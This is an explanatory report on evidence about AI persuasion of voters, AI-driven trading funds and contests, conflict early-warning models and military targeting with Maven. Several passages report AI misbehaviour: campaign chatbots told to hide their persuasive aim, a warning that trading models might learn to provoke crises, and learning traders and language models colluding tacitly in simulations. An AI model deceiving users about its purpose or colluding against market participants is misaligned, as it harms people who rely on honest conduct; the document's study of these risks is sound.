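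Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not tend to gain more petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

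A correlation based on 15 combinations is very imprecise. If the combinations are treated as independent, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.55. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship with opinion harder to see. But the researchers also found that the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did, which helps explain the result. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about it, but may need a reminder to sign. Studies that measure only opinions could therefore miss much of a chatbot's value to a campaign, or lead the campaign to choose the wrong chatbot.

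### What remains after a month and after ten

How quickly persuasion fades matters to anyone trying to influence a vote on a fixed date. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect in the election experiments remained after more than a month.

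The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the original conversations about policy, the researchers invited all 4,055 participants back, and 2,782 answered again.

| Persuader | Effect immediately | Effect after 5 to 10 months | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
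| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much people donated.

About 14 percent of the AI's effect was left, which suggests that fading slows down. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 percent every month, only about 1 percent would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, and the later effect could be as small as 0.4 points. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

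Even a small effect after ten months is evidence that the opinion change was real. Participants in persuasion experiments may report what they think the researchers want to hear, but few would still do so that much later. Such a small effect also makes a single conversation a poor basis for a lasting advantage. A campaign could try to renew the effect by talking to people repeatedly, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list among the questions for future experiments.

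### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label giving this notice on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. All participants talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

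Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label probably made little difference because people knew this anyway, with at least 98 percent of every group recognising that they had talked with an AI. Another group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to defend a specific position and hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. This group also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, so campaigns have a good reason not to disclose such instructions voluntarily.

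A more general warning may also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told Americans that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. From two experiments with 3,208 participants, they estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent without significantly reducing people's general trust in AI. That percentage depends on how the experiments are combined. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced that by an average of about 2.1 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter.

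*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent.

Warnings have had less effect in other settings. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, although the margin of error includes a reduction of about half. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a shopping chatbot that recommended sponsored products. When they labelled those products and warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some of them, the share who chose a sponsored product fell from about 61 to 55.5 percent, a difference that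 could be due to chance. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and many still changed their minds.

Orchinik and Rand tested only political questions, where both sides usually have reasonable arguments, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. The wording may also matter, because learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose gives people a reason to suspect everything it says, whereas a "Sponsored" label is familiar from ordinary advertising. Participants saw the warning only once in these experiments, and people might get used to one they see every day.

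### Paid attention and a missing opponent

The participants in the contest with expert persuaders earned about £12 an hour, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. They had volunteered for a study and knew they would have to read and reply. A voter who receives an unexpected campaign message can delete it, and researchers would need campaign records to know how many do. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of a conversation on people who stay in it. People who would never agree to one may also be harder to persuade.

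In the political experiments, participants heard from only one side. In a real campaign, the other side would answer. The simplest guess is that opposing effects add up, so if an AI moved someone 13 points one way and a debater then moved them 8 points back, 5 points would remain, though nobody has shown this. An opponent could also point out false claims, which participants mostly failed to notice. Two opposing campaigns using the same model might cancel each other out. The election experiments are consistent with this, since the chatbots gained votes for whichever candidate they supported.

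Researchers have had two AI persuaders debate each other mainly to test whether this helps people find the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a factual claim, and a human judge could question either of them. The study compared this with a single AI arguing for an assigned answer, and concluded that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that people corrected their judgments after hearing two opposing debaters. Both studies concern claims that are either right or wrong, while most policy questions have no agreed answer. To measure how an opponent changes the effect of political persuasion, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear one side, the other, both or neither, and question them again months later.

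## Trading records: what happens with real money

Every share a trader buys comes from someone willing to sell it, so trading records show results against opponents, which most persuasion experiments leave out. They also include trading costs, which many backtests ignore. But successful traders keep their methods secret and unsuccessful ones rarely publicize their results, so the most reliable records come from funds that have to report bad years as well as good ones.

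### Funds that use machine learning

The American investment firm AQR runs a mutual fund with about 2,000 long and short positions. Hyatt reports in *Πώς η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη διπλασίασε τις περιουσίες τριών δισεκατομμυριούχων* that the fund gained 26.5 percent in 2025 and averaged 19.6 percent a year over five years, compared with about 8 percent for most funds of its type. American mutual funds must publish audited accounts, so there is little doubt about the returns.

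Machine learning's contribution is much less clear. AQR now uses it to find interactions between signals and to adjust each signal's weight, which people used to decide. Bryan Kelly, who leads this work, co-wrote the study favouring models with more parameters than observations. The five-year period began as AQR was emerging from a long run of poor results, during which its assets fell from $226 billion to less than $100 billion. Its recovery coincided with its full adoption of machine learning, and outsiders can't tell what the fund would have earned without it.

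AIA Macro, a fund run by the hedge-fund firm Bridgewater, is a more direct test because it bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. It has returned 13.2 percent a year since late 2023 and manages over $4.5 billion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. By 29 September 2026, it was up 16.4 percent for the year, compared with about 7 percent for the average hedge fund.

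Bridgewater's older flagship fund, Pure Alpha, did better than AIA Macro. It gained 34 percent in 2025 and another 18.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. AIA Macro gained 11 percent in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). An investor who put $100 into each fund at the start of 2025 would have had about $159 in Pure Alpha and $129 in AIA Macro by the end of September 2026. Pure Alpha may have taken more risk, so its higher returns don't show that its methods are better, but they give no sign that machine learning beat those methods.

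HedgeFundsList's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*, which copies data from regulatory filings, shows that AIA Macro is audited yearly. An audit can confirm the returns but not their cause. The fund's record also appears to include returns from a trial period. Bridgewater first tested the strategy on about $100 million of Pure Alpha's money, then launched the fund the following summer (Fortune, 2024). Firms can test many strategies this way and launch only the ones that do well, so trial returns tend to be higher than those clients later get.

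### AI-run exchange-traded funds

Shares of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) trade on a stock exchange, so anyone can check the fund's performance daily. NerdWallet's *The Best AI ETFs and How to Start Investing* (2026) lists six that use AI to choose investments. The S&P 500 index rose 11.5 percent over the same nine months.

| Fund | Return from January to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| QRAFT AI Enhanced U.S. Large Cap Momentum | 26.1% |
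| VanEck Social Sentiment | 18.4% |
| WisdomTree U.S. AI Enhanced Value | 11.1% |
| WisdomTree International AI Enhanced Value | 10.4% |
| Amplify AI Powered Equity | 9.0% |
| StockSnips AI-Powered Sentiment | 7.3% |

Only two of the six beat the index. The best performer buys shares that have already been rising, so a comparison with an ordinary momentum fund is needed to tell whether AI improved its returns.

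The Amplify fund, which started in October 2017, has the longest record of any AI-driven ETF. It also trailed the index in 2023. The Daily Upside's *AI-Run ETFs Keep Missing the Mark* attributed this at the time to the fund's low ratings of the big technology companies, whose shares were soaring because of AI. After almost nine years, the fund had attracted only $122 million, according to Pensions & Investments' *AIEQ* (2026).

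Lists of current funds leave out the ones that closed, which usually did badly, so average returns calculated from these lists tend to be too high. This is called survivorship bias. Of ten AI-run ETFs that the research firm CXO Advisory compared, eight still exist. If those eight had returned an average of 10 percent a year and the two closed funds had returned nothing, the average for all ten would be 8 percent, but an investor who looked only at the survivors would see 10.

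Mckinsey (2026), in *FINQ AI-Managed ETFs Post 23.51% and 23.83% Since Inception*, reports that both ETFs from the start-up FINQ had gained about twice as much as the S&P 500 since they began trading in February. One of them holds equal amounts long and short, so a rising market doesn't explain its gain. But seven months is a very short record, and companies with poor early results are unlikely to announce them.

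### Language models with $10,000 each

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. All six had identical instructions. Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63 percent, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

In the next season, eight models traded American technology shares in four contests with different rules, again starting each with $10,000. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their capital. xAI's Grok 4.20 won, making money in all four contests and gaining 12 percent on average, according to Nof1's announcement in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other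 seven models therefore made money in only 2 of their 28 attempts.

If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance that some model would profit in all four of its contests would be about 1 in 300. But all four contests covered the same two weeks and similar shares, so one correct guess about the direction of technology shares could have produced all four profits.

Some models lost money by trading too often. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. If each trade were worth $5,000 and cost 0.05 percent, or $2.50, Grok would pay $395 and Qwen $3,545, more than a third of its starting money. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also says models mistime their trades and choose the wrong size. He thinks language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate supporting software. His company sells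 a system for building trading agents, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

Results elsewhere are similar. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests, and Business Standard reports that at least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable model in every contest is weak evidence of skill, because if each of eight models had an independent 50 percent chance of a profit, at least one would make money 99.6 percent of the time.

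Researchers have also run live tests with simulated money. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) gave each of its agents $10,000 in simulated capital starting in November 2025 and found that models could explain finance much better than they could trade. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) similarly found that high scores on standard tests don't carry over to trading. These tests avoid look-ahead bias, but simulated orders can't raise the price the buyer pays, as real orders can.

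These results come from late-2025 models that had little of the data and software a hedge fund would add. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season that would let models search the web and think for longer. Secrecy also biases the public record against successful strategies, the opposite of survivorship bias. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but that when such strategies begin to work, their owners will keep quiet.

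### From $35 to $1.94 million

The most striking claim comes from prediction markets. Hindustan Times reports that the Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch, which bet where its AI disagreed with the market, had gained 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

Luck could easily explain FutureSearch's $6,000 gain. If it had placed 100 independent $1,000 bets at even odds, chance alone would typically have moved the result by about $10,000 in either direction. A system with no skill would have gained at least $6,000 about 31 percent of the time.

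The $1.94 million is harder to explain this way. It is about 55,400 times the original stake. When every bet is fair, gamblers on average end with what they started with, so

chance of multiplying a stake by M ≤ 1/M

If luck alone were responsible, one such success would therefore require about 55,400 people to each start with $35 and bet aggressively enough to risk losing nearly all of it. Their stakes would total $1.94 million, the amount the one winner would take home. A large exchange may have that many customers, but probably few of them bet this way, and trading fees would raise the number needed.

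A moderate amount of skill could produce the same result with far fewer attempts. Suppose the forecaster described earlier, who can buy contracts worth an expected 64 cents for 50 cents, stakes 28 percent of their money each time. That share gives the fastest long-run growth, about 4 percent per bet. Reaching $1.94 million would take about 275 bets, one after another, or between one and two a day for seven months. A skilled forecaster would still need some luck to survive the swings, and a list of record returns includes only the people who had that luck. The developer's full trading history would help show whether the returns came from skill, because thousands of small winning bets would be much stronger evidence of it than a few enormous ones.

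The calculation also assumes that the trader can always buy as much as they want at 50 cents. In a thin market, where few people are trading, they can't. Suppose sellers offer 200 contracts at 50 cents, 500 at 55, 1,000 at 60 and the rest at 66. For a buyer who correctly values them at 64 cents, the profits are:

| Price | Contracts | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 200 | $100 | $28 |
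| 55 cents | 500 | $275 | $45 |
| 60 cents | 1,000 | $600 | $40 |

Someone with $100 can expect a return of 28 percent, but only 1,700 contracts are available, and buying all of them brings an expected profit of $113. For someone with $1 million, that is a return of about 0.01 percent. This limit on how much money a strategy can use is called its capacity. The developer has said that he couldn't repeat his gain of 55,400 times, which would have turned his $1.94 million into more than $100 billion.

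Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI succeeds on these markets mainly through speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can search and bet on hundreds of markets a week. The blog also reports a founder's claim that his company was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a portfolio protected against general market movements. That would be a remarkable result, but it rests on the founder's word, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, acknowledges that it could be luck.

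### How long it takes to be sure

The rule of thumb used earlier for backtests, the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, gives a t-statistic. An investor with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, about that of the American stock market, needs 16 years of returns to expect a t of 2. Even then, the actual t would fall below 2 about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing the test, the investor would need about 31 years.

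AIA Macro's record covers less than three years. Its volatility isn't public, but if it is 10 percent a year and safe investments paid 4.5 percent, its Sharpe ratio would be (13.2 − 4.5)/10, or 0.87, and its t-statistic about 1.5. With only seven months of data, FINQ would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 to reach a t-statistic of 2. Among 100 funds with no skill, two or three would reach that threshold by luck, so an investor who picks the best record from a long list should require a higher t-statistic.

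Few AI systems will stay the same for even one year, let alone 16. If a fund replaces its language model every few months, its investors have to assume that the new model will trade as well as the old one. A trading record in prediction markets can be judged much sooner, because hundreds of bets can settle in a season. The trader who pays 50 cents for contracts worth 64 cents could expect a t-statistic of 2 after about 47 independent bets.

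### Signals that fade

By the time a record is convincing, other traders may have found the same signal. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 published predictors of stock returns. The returns were 26 percent lower in the period after the original data ended, and 58 percent lower after publication. A signal that earned 1 percent a month in the original study would earn 0.74 percent in new data and 0.42 percent after publication. McLean and Pontiff used the first fall to estimate how much luck and selective reporting had inflated the original results. They attributed the further fall after publication to investors who learned of the signals and traded on them.

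Something similar may be happening to strategies that use language models to read news. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) used GPT-4's headline labels to build a long-short strategy covering 4,123 American companies. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell in each successive period. The last column gives a rough standard error, equal to 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

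| Period | Sharpe ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The first and last figures differ by a little over two standard errors, so the decline is probably real. Its cause is less certain, because more than half of the decline came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and market conditions also changed over these years. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive. Lopez-Lira said in an i3 Invest interview, *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, that the basic strategy had probably stopped working already, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

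Few people could have profited from the strategy, even at its best. It earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before costs, but if it replaced all its holdings daily, a cost of 0.09 percent per trade would have eliminated the profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang consider it practical only for traders with very low costs, such as market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell. The remaining profit was in news that was difficult to interpret. Prices adjusted quickly to company earnings and clinical trials, but slowly to news such as executives trading their own company's shares. Better language models should eliminate that delay too, although by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument some profit must remain to cover the cost of analyzing the news.

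### When traders share a model

Competition makes prices more accurate partly because different traders make different mistakes. If each trader's estimate of a share's value has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the error in each trader's estimate has a standard deviation of σ, the average error of 100 traders has a standard deviation of one tenth of σ when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it is about 0.71σ, and adding more traders hardly reduces it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that markets can turn naive individual trades into efficient prices only when the errors are independent. A thousand funds that use the same language model could break this condition by all misreading the same announcement.

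They would also tend to own the same shares. If one fund has to sell, the price falls and the others lose money. Some then reach their loss limits and sell too, which lowers the price again. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) describes signs of such crowding in data from the bank Goldman Sachs. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which stock-picking, computer-driven and multi-strategy hedge funds all fell by more than 0.8 percent. In 2026 there were three such days by mid-October. But the funds had crowded into shares of AI companies, which human managers also wanted to own, so this is not evidence that AI models caused the crowding. The models in Alpha Arena also behaved differently from one another. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones.

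Central banks have warned about the risk more than they have reported seeing it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making it worse. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely without being told to.

### Collusion without instructions

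In an experiment, trading programs learned harmful behaviour without being instructed to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several traders had private information about an asset (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025). Each trader was a program that learned by trial and error which trades made money. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to trade cautiously on their information and earned more than they would have by competing.

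A simplified example with two traders shows why caution is profitable. If both trade cautiously, prices reveal little and each earns 10. If one trades aggressively, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both trade aggressively, each earns 7. In a single round, each trader earns more by trading aggressively, whatever the other does, so competition should leave them with 7 each.

Dou and colleagues found two ways the programs avoided this. In the first, the traders retaliate against a suspicious price movement by trading aggressively. A trader that stops cooperating gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every round of retaliation. This works only when random trading is low enough for the movement to stand out and many other investors ignore the information.

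The second way is a learning error. An aggressive trade may be profitable on average, but random price movements can turn any single attempt into a loss. A program that loses on its first few attempts may abandon aggressive trades and never learn that they are profitable. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously without any threat of retaliation. The effect persists even in efficient markets. It makes prices less informative and reduces liquidity, the ease with which other investors can trade.

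Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and, according to the Wharton study, there was none. The distinction matters legally, since regulators would struggle to prosecute a learning error, but it matters less to other investors, who get worse prices either way.

More seriously, the result may not carry over to real markets. The simulated traders all learned in similar ways, and the learning error protects their profits only while they all share it. A rival that kept testing aggressive trades would discover that they are profitable and could take much of the profit. Language models may also behave differently from these traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulated auctions in which some models colluded more readily than others, and letting the sellers talk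 to each other made collusion more likely.

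## The record in real conflicts: warning, planning and deception

Most traders learn within months whether their forecasts were worth the money, but an army may wait years for a war that tests its forecasts, and both sides then keep much of the record secret. Governments and armed forces want AI to warn them that a conflict will start, to find and rank targets once it has started, and to judge how an enemy will react to a plan. Researchers have publicly scored the accuracy of warnings for years, but official figures on targeting mostly concern speed, and hardly any predictions of an enemy's reactions have been scored.

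### How a warning system works

Researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which forecasts how many people will die each month in fighting that involves a government. It makes forecasts for every country and, within Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres wide. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) reports that the country forecasts use 123 inputs, including past violence, politics, the economy, population and the environment.

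A model learns from past months how these inputs relate to deaths several months later. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works in two steps. It first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a square that month, and then how many will die if anyone does. The forecast is a list of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of any deaths is 20 percent, 800 of the tolls are zero and the other 200 come from the second step. Deep learning hasn't yet fulfilled its promise in this field, probably because conflict is so rare, so the team used decision trees.

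Users need the whole list of possible death tolls because an average can hide a small chance of a disaster. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths, which averages 1.2 deaths. A 60 percent chance of two deaths has the same average, but an aid agency would prepare for it very differently.

To score such a forecast, researchers in effect calculate a Brier score for every possible death toll and add them up:

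score = Σ (stated chance of at most x deaths − o)², for x = 0, 1, 2, …

Here o is 1 if the actual toll was at most x and 0 if it was higher. Suppose a forecast gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of exactly ten. It scores 0.1 if nobody dies and 8.1 if ten people die. A forecast of zero deaths scores 0 and 10 in the same two cases. If the 10 percent chance is correct, the first forecast averages 0.9 and the forecast of zero averages 1.0, so even an ideal forecaster would beat a forecast of zero by only a modest margin.

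### Scores against simple baselines

Mittermaier and colleagues tested their model on six past years, using only data from before each year. The table compares its average scores with those of three baselines. The first always forecasts zero deaths, and the other two treat the past year's death tolls as the range of possibilities for the next.

| Year | Two-step model | Always zero | Past year, same square | Past year, square and neighbours |
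|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 |

The model beat the baselines every year. If it and a single baseline were equally good, that would happen by luck only about once in 64 tries. Its lead over a forecast of zero was 10 to 13 percent in the first three years, below 2 percent in 2021 and 2022, and 4 percent in 2023. In 2021 and 2022, a few extreme death tolls dominated the average, and no method came close to forecasting them. The model's average lead over each year's best baseline was 0.007. In the team's simulations, a forecaster would gain roughly that much by correctly placing another 3 or 4 percent of the violent squares, or a somewhat larger share if its estimates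 of the death tolls were poor.

Other comparisons with baselines have been less encouraging. Hegre and colleagues report that a forecast of "no change" beat most teams on common measures in an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), still concludes that complex models are perhaps the best single tools available.

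In the next contest, 13 teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a baseline that forecasts the coming months will resemble recent ones, was leading for both countries and squares. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models later ranked first among the contributions for squares, though that ranking may not have included baselines such as Conflictology.

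### Why new wars are harder

Past violence in and around a place is consistently the best predictor of future violence there, according to *The Currents of Conflict* (2025). This makes some forecasts easy. Hegre (2020) reports, for example, that in January 2020 VIEWS expected near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It can also mean that a forecast does little more than repeat last year's pattern of violence, spread over a wider area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows this for the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, where VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares reached that level.

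Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how much the risk of conflict depends on past violence. Just after a conflict ends, the chance that it will restart the next month is close to 40 percent. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is about 0.2 percent. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks come within two years of earlier violence. That share is high partly because they count any month with a death as conflict, so a death after a single quiet month counts as a new outbreak.

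How often a warning is right depends on these base rates. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without one. In 10,000 country-months just after a conflict, it would catch 3,200 of 4,000 outbreaks and give 300 false alarms, so 91 percent of its warnings would be right. In 10,000 country-months after a long peace, it would catch 16 of 20 outbreaks and give 499 false alarms. Only 3 percent of those warnings would be right, even though the system's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases.

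Mueller and Rauh tried to improve forecasts of outbreaks after a long peace by using more than 4 million newspaper articles. They report that the news text helps, partly through topics unrelated to violence, such as trade and business, which tend to go with lower risk. This is encouraging because newspapers change daily, while poverty and ethnic divisions change so slowly that forecasters can use them to identify a country at risk but not the month in which fighting will start. Mittermaier and colleagues' model has the same weakness. It gave one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, less than a 1 percent chance of deaths before many people died there.

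In 2011, researchers at PRIO forecast the chance of civil war in every country for each year to 2050. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) checked those forecasts against events up to 2018. If a forecast of at least 30 percent counts as a warning, the model caught nearly 70 percent of wars, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, it caught only 30 percent. The results at the 30 percent threshold were fairly close to those of a backtest in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, which caught 79 percent of wars but gave more false alarms. However, the model was also forecasting whether existing wars would continue, which is easier than predicting new ones, and it missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011.

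Wars between states are rarer still. *Catching the trigger*, by the Hague think tank HCSS, notes that the successes of systems such as VIEWS had not extended to such wars. A defence ministry that wants to know whether a peaceful neighbour will invade therefore needs the kind of forecast with the weakest record.

### Finding and ranking targets

Militaries have plenty of data for targeting. The technology officer of a satellite company told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software do some of this work, at first on drone footage. The data company Palantir became its main contractor after Google withdrew.

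CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current product. The American command for the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone pictures, and a person checks the label. The software then lists the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target, with their distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. A language model, until recently Anthropic's Claude, answers questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

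The United States first deployed Maven in support of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, but there is little public evidence of how well it worked there. Officials have published more about the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

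Most claims about what Maven contributed come from people who use, run or sell it.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the operation |
| One system replaces eight or nine | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition | An unnamed official at the agency that produced Maven's image-recognition models |
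| The number of users doubles every six months | Palantir |
| About 20 people match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 |

It is hard to judge AI's contribution from the strike totals. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Cooper described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may count different things. The total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available. Hvylya reports that the command keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, so many of the targets may have been listed before the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says only that AI "seemingly" enabled the pace. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor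 (2026) on how Maven had performed.

None of these accounts gives an error rate for Maven. The nearest figure is for Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* puts its false positive rate at 10 percent. That figure can't be assumed to apply to Maven, because Lavender marked people as suspected militants, while Maven mostly handles sites and equipment.

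The worst known error of the campaign may have had little to do with AI. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly children. According to Klare, the military's preliminary assessment was that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. A faster system would not have corrected the map in either case, and it leaves people less time to notice that the map is old. If a team of 20, with half on duty at any time, had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention.

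Cooper says humans always make the final decision, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warns that this approval could become a formality if people come to trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. An audit could measure this bias by secretly adding known errors to the list and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Predicting the enemy's reaction

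Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, accepts that AI has transformed targeting but argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that it can't prevent strategic surprise. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says a system that cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. In one of Brenner's cases, Iran was hit at that pace and still surprised the American president, who had been certain that its government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

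His first reason is missing data, since spies and satellites reveal little about closed countries such as North Korea. AI can relieve part of this problem, because software may find the one useful intercept when a state has collected more than its analysts can read. But if a leader has told nobody about a decision, or hasn't yet made it, there is no intercept for even a better model to find.

Brenner also argues that a system trained on the past will predict that the past will repeat. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because of a political disagreement. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. People make this mistake too, then, and a well-built system might avoid some of it. Suppose the chance of missiles is 5 percent and flights would spot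 them nine times in ten. If flights find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent, but if nobody flies, it stays at 5 percent. Software that distinguished between these cases could have recommended a flight. Mittermaier and colleagues also build their model so that it never rules out violence anywhere. But giving unprecedented events a small probability doesn't show which of them will happen.

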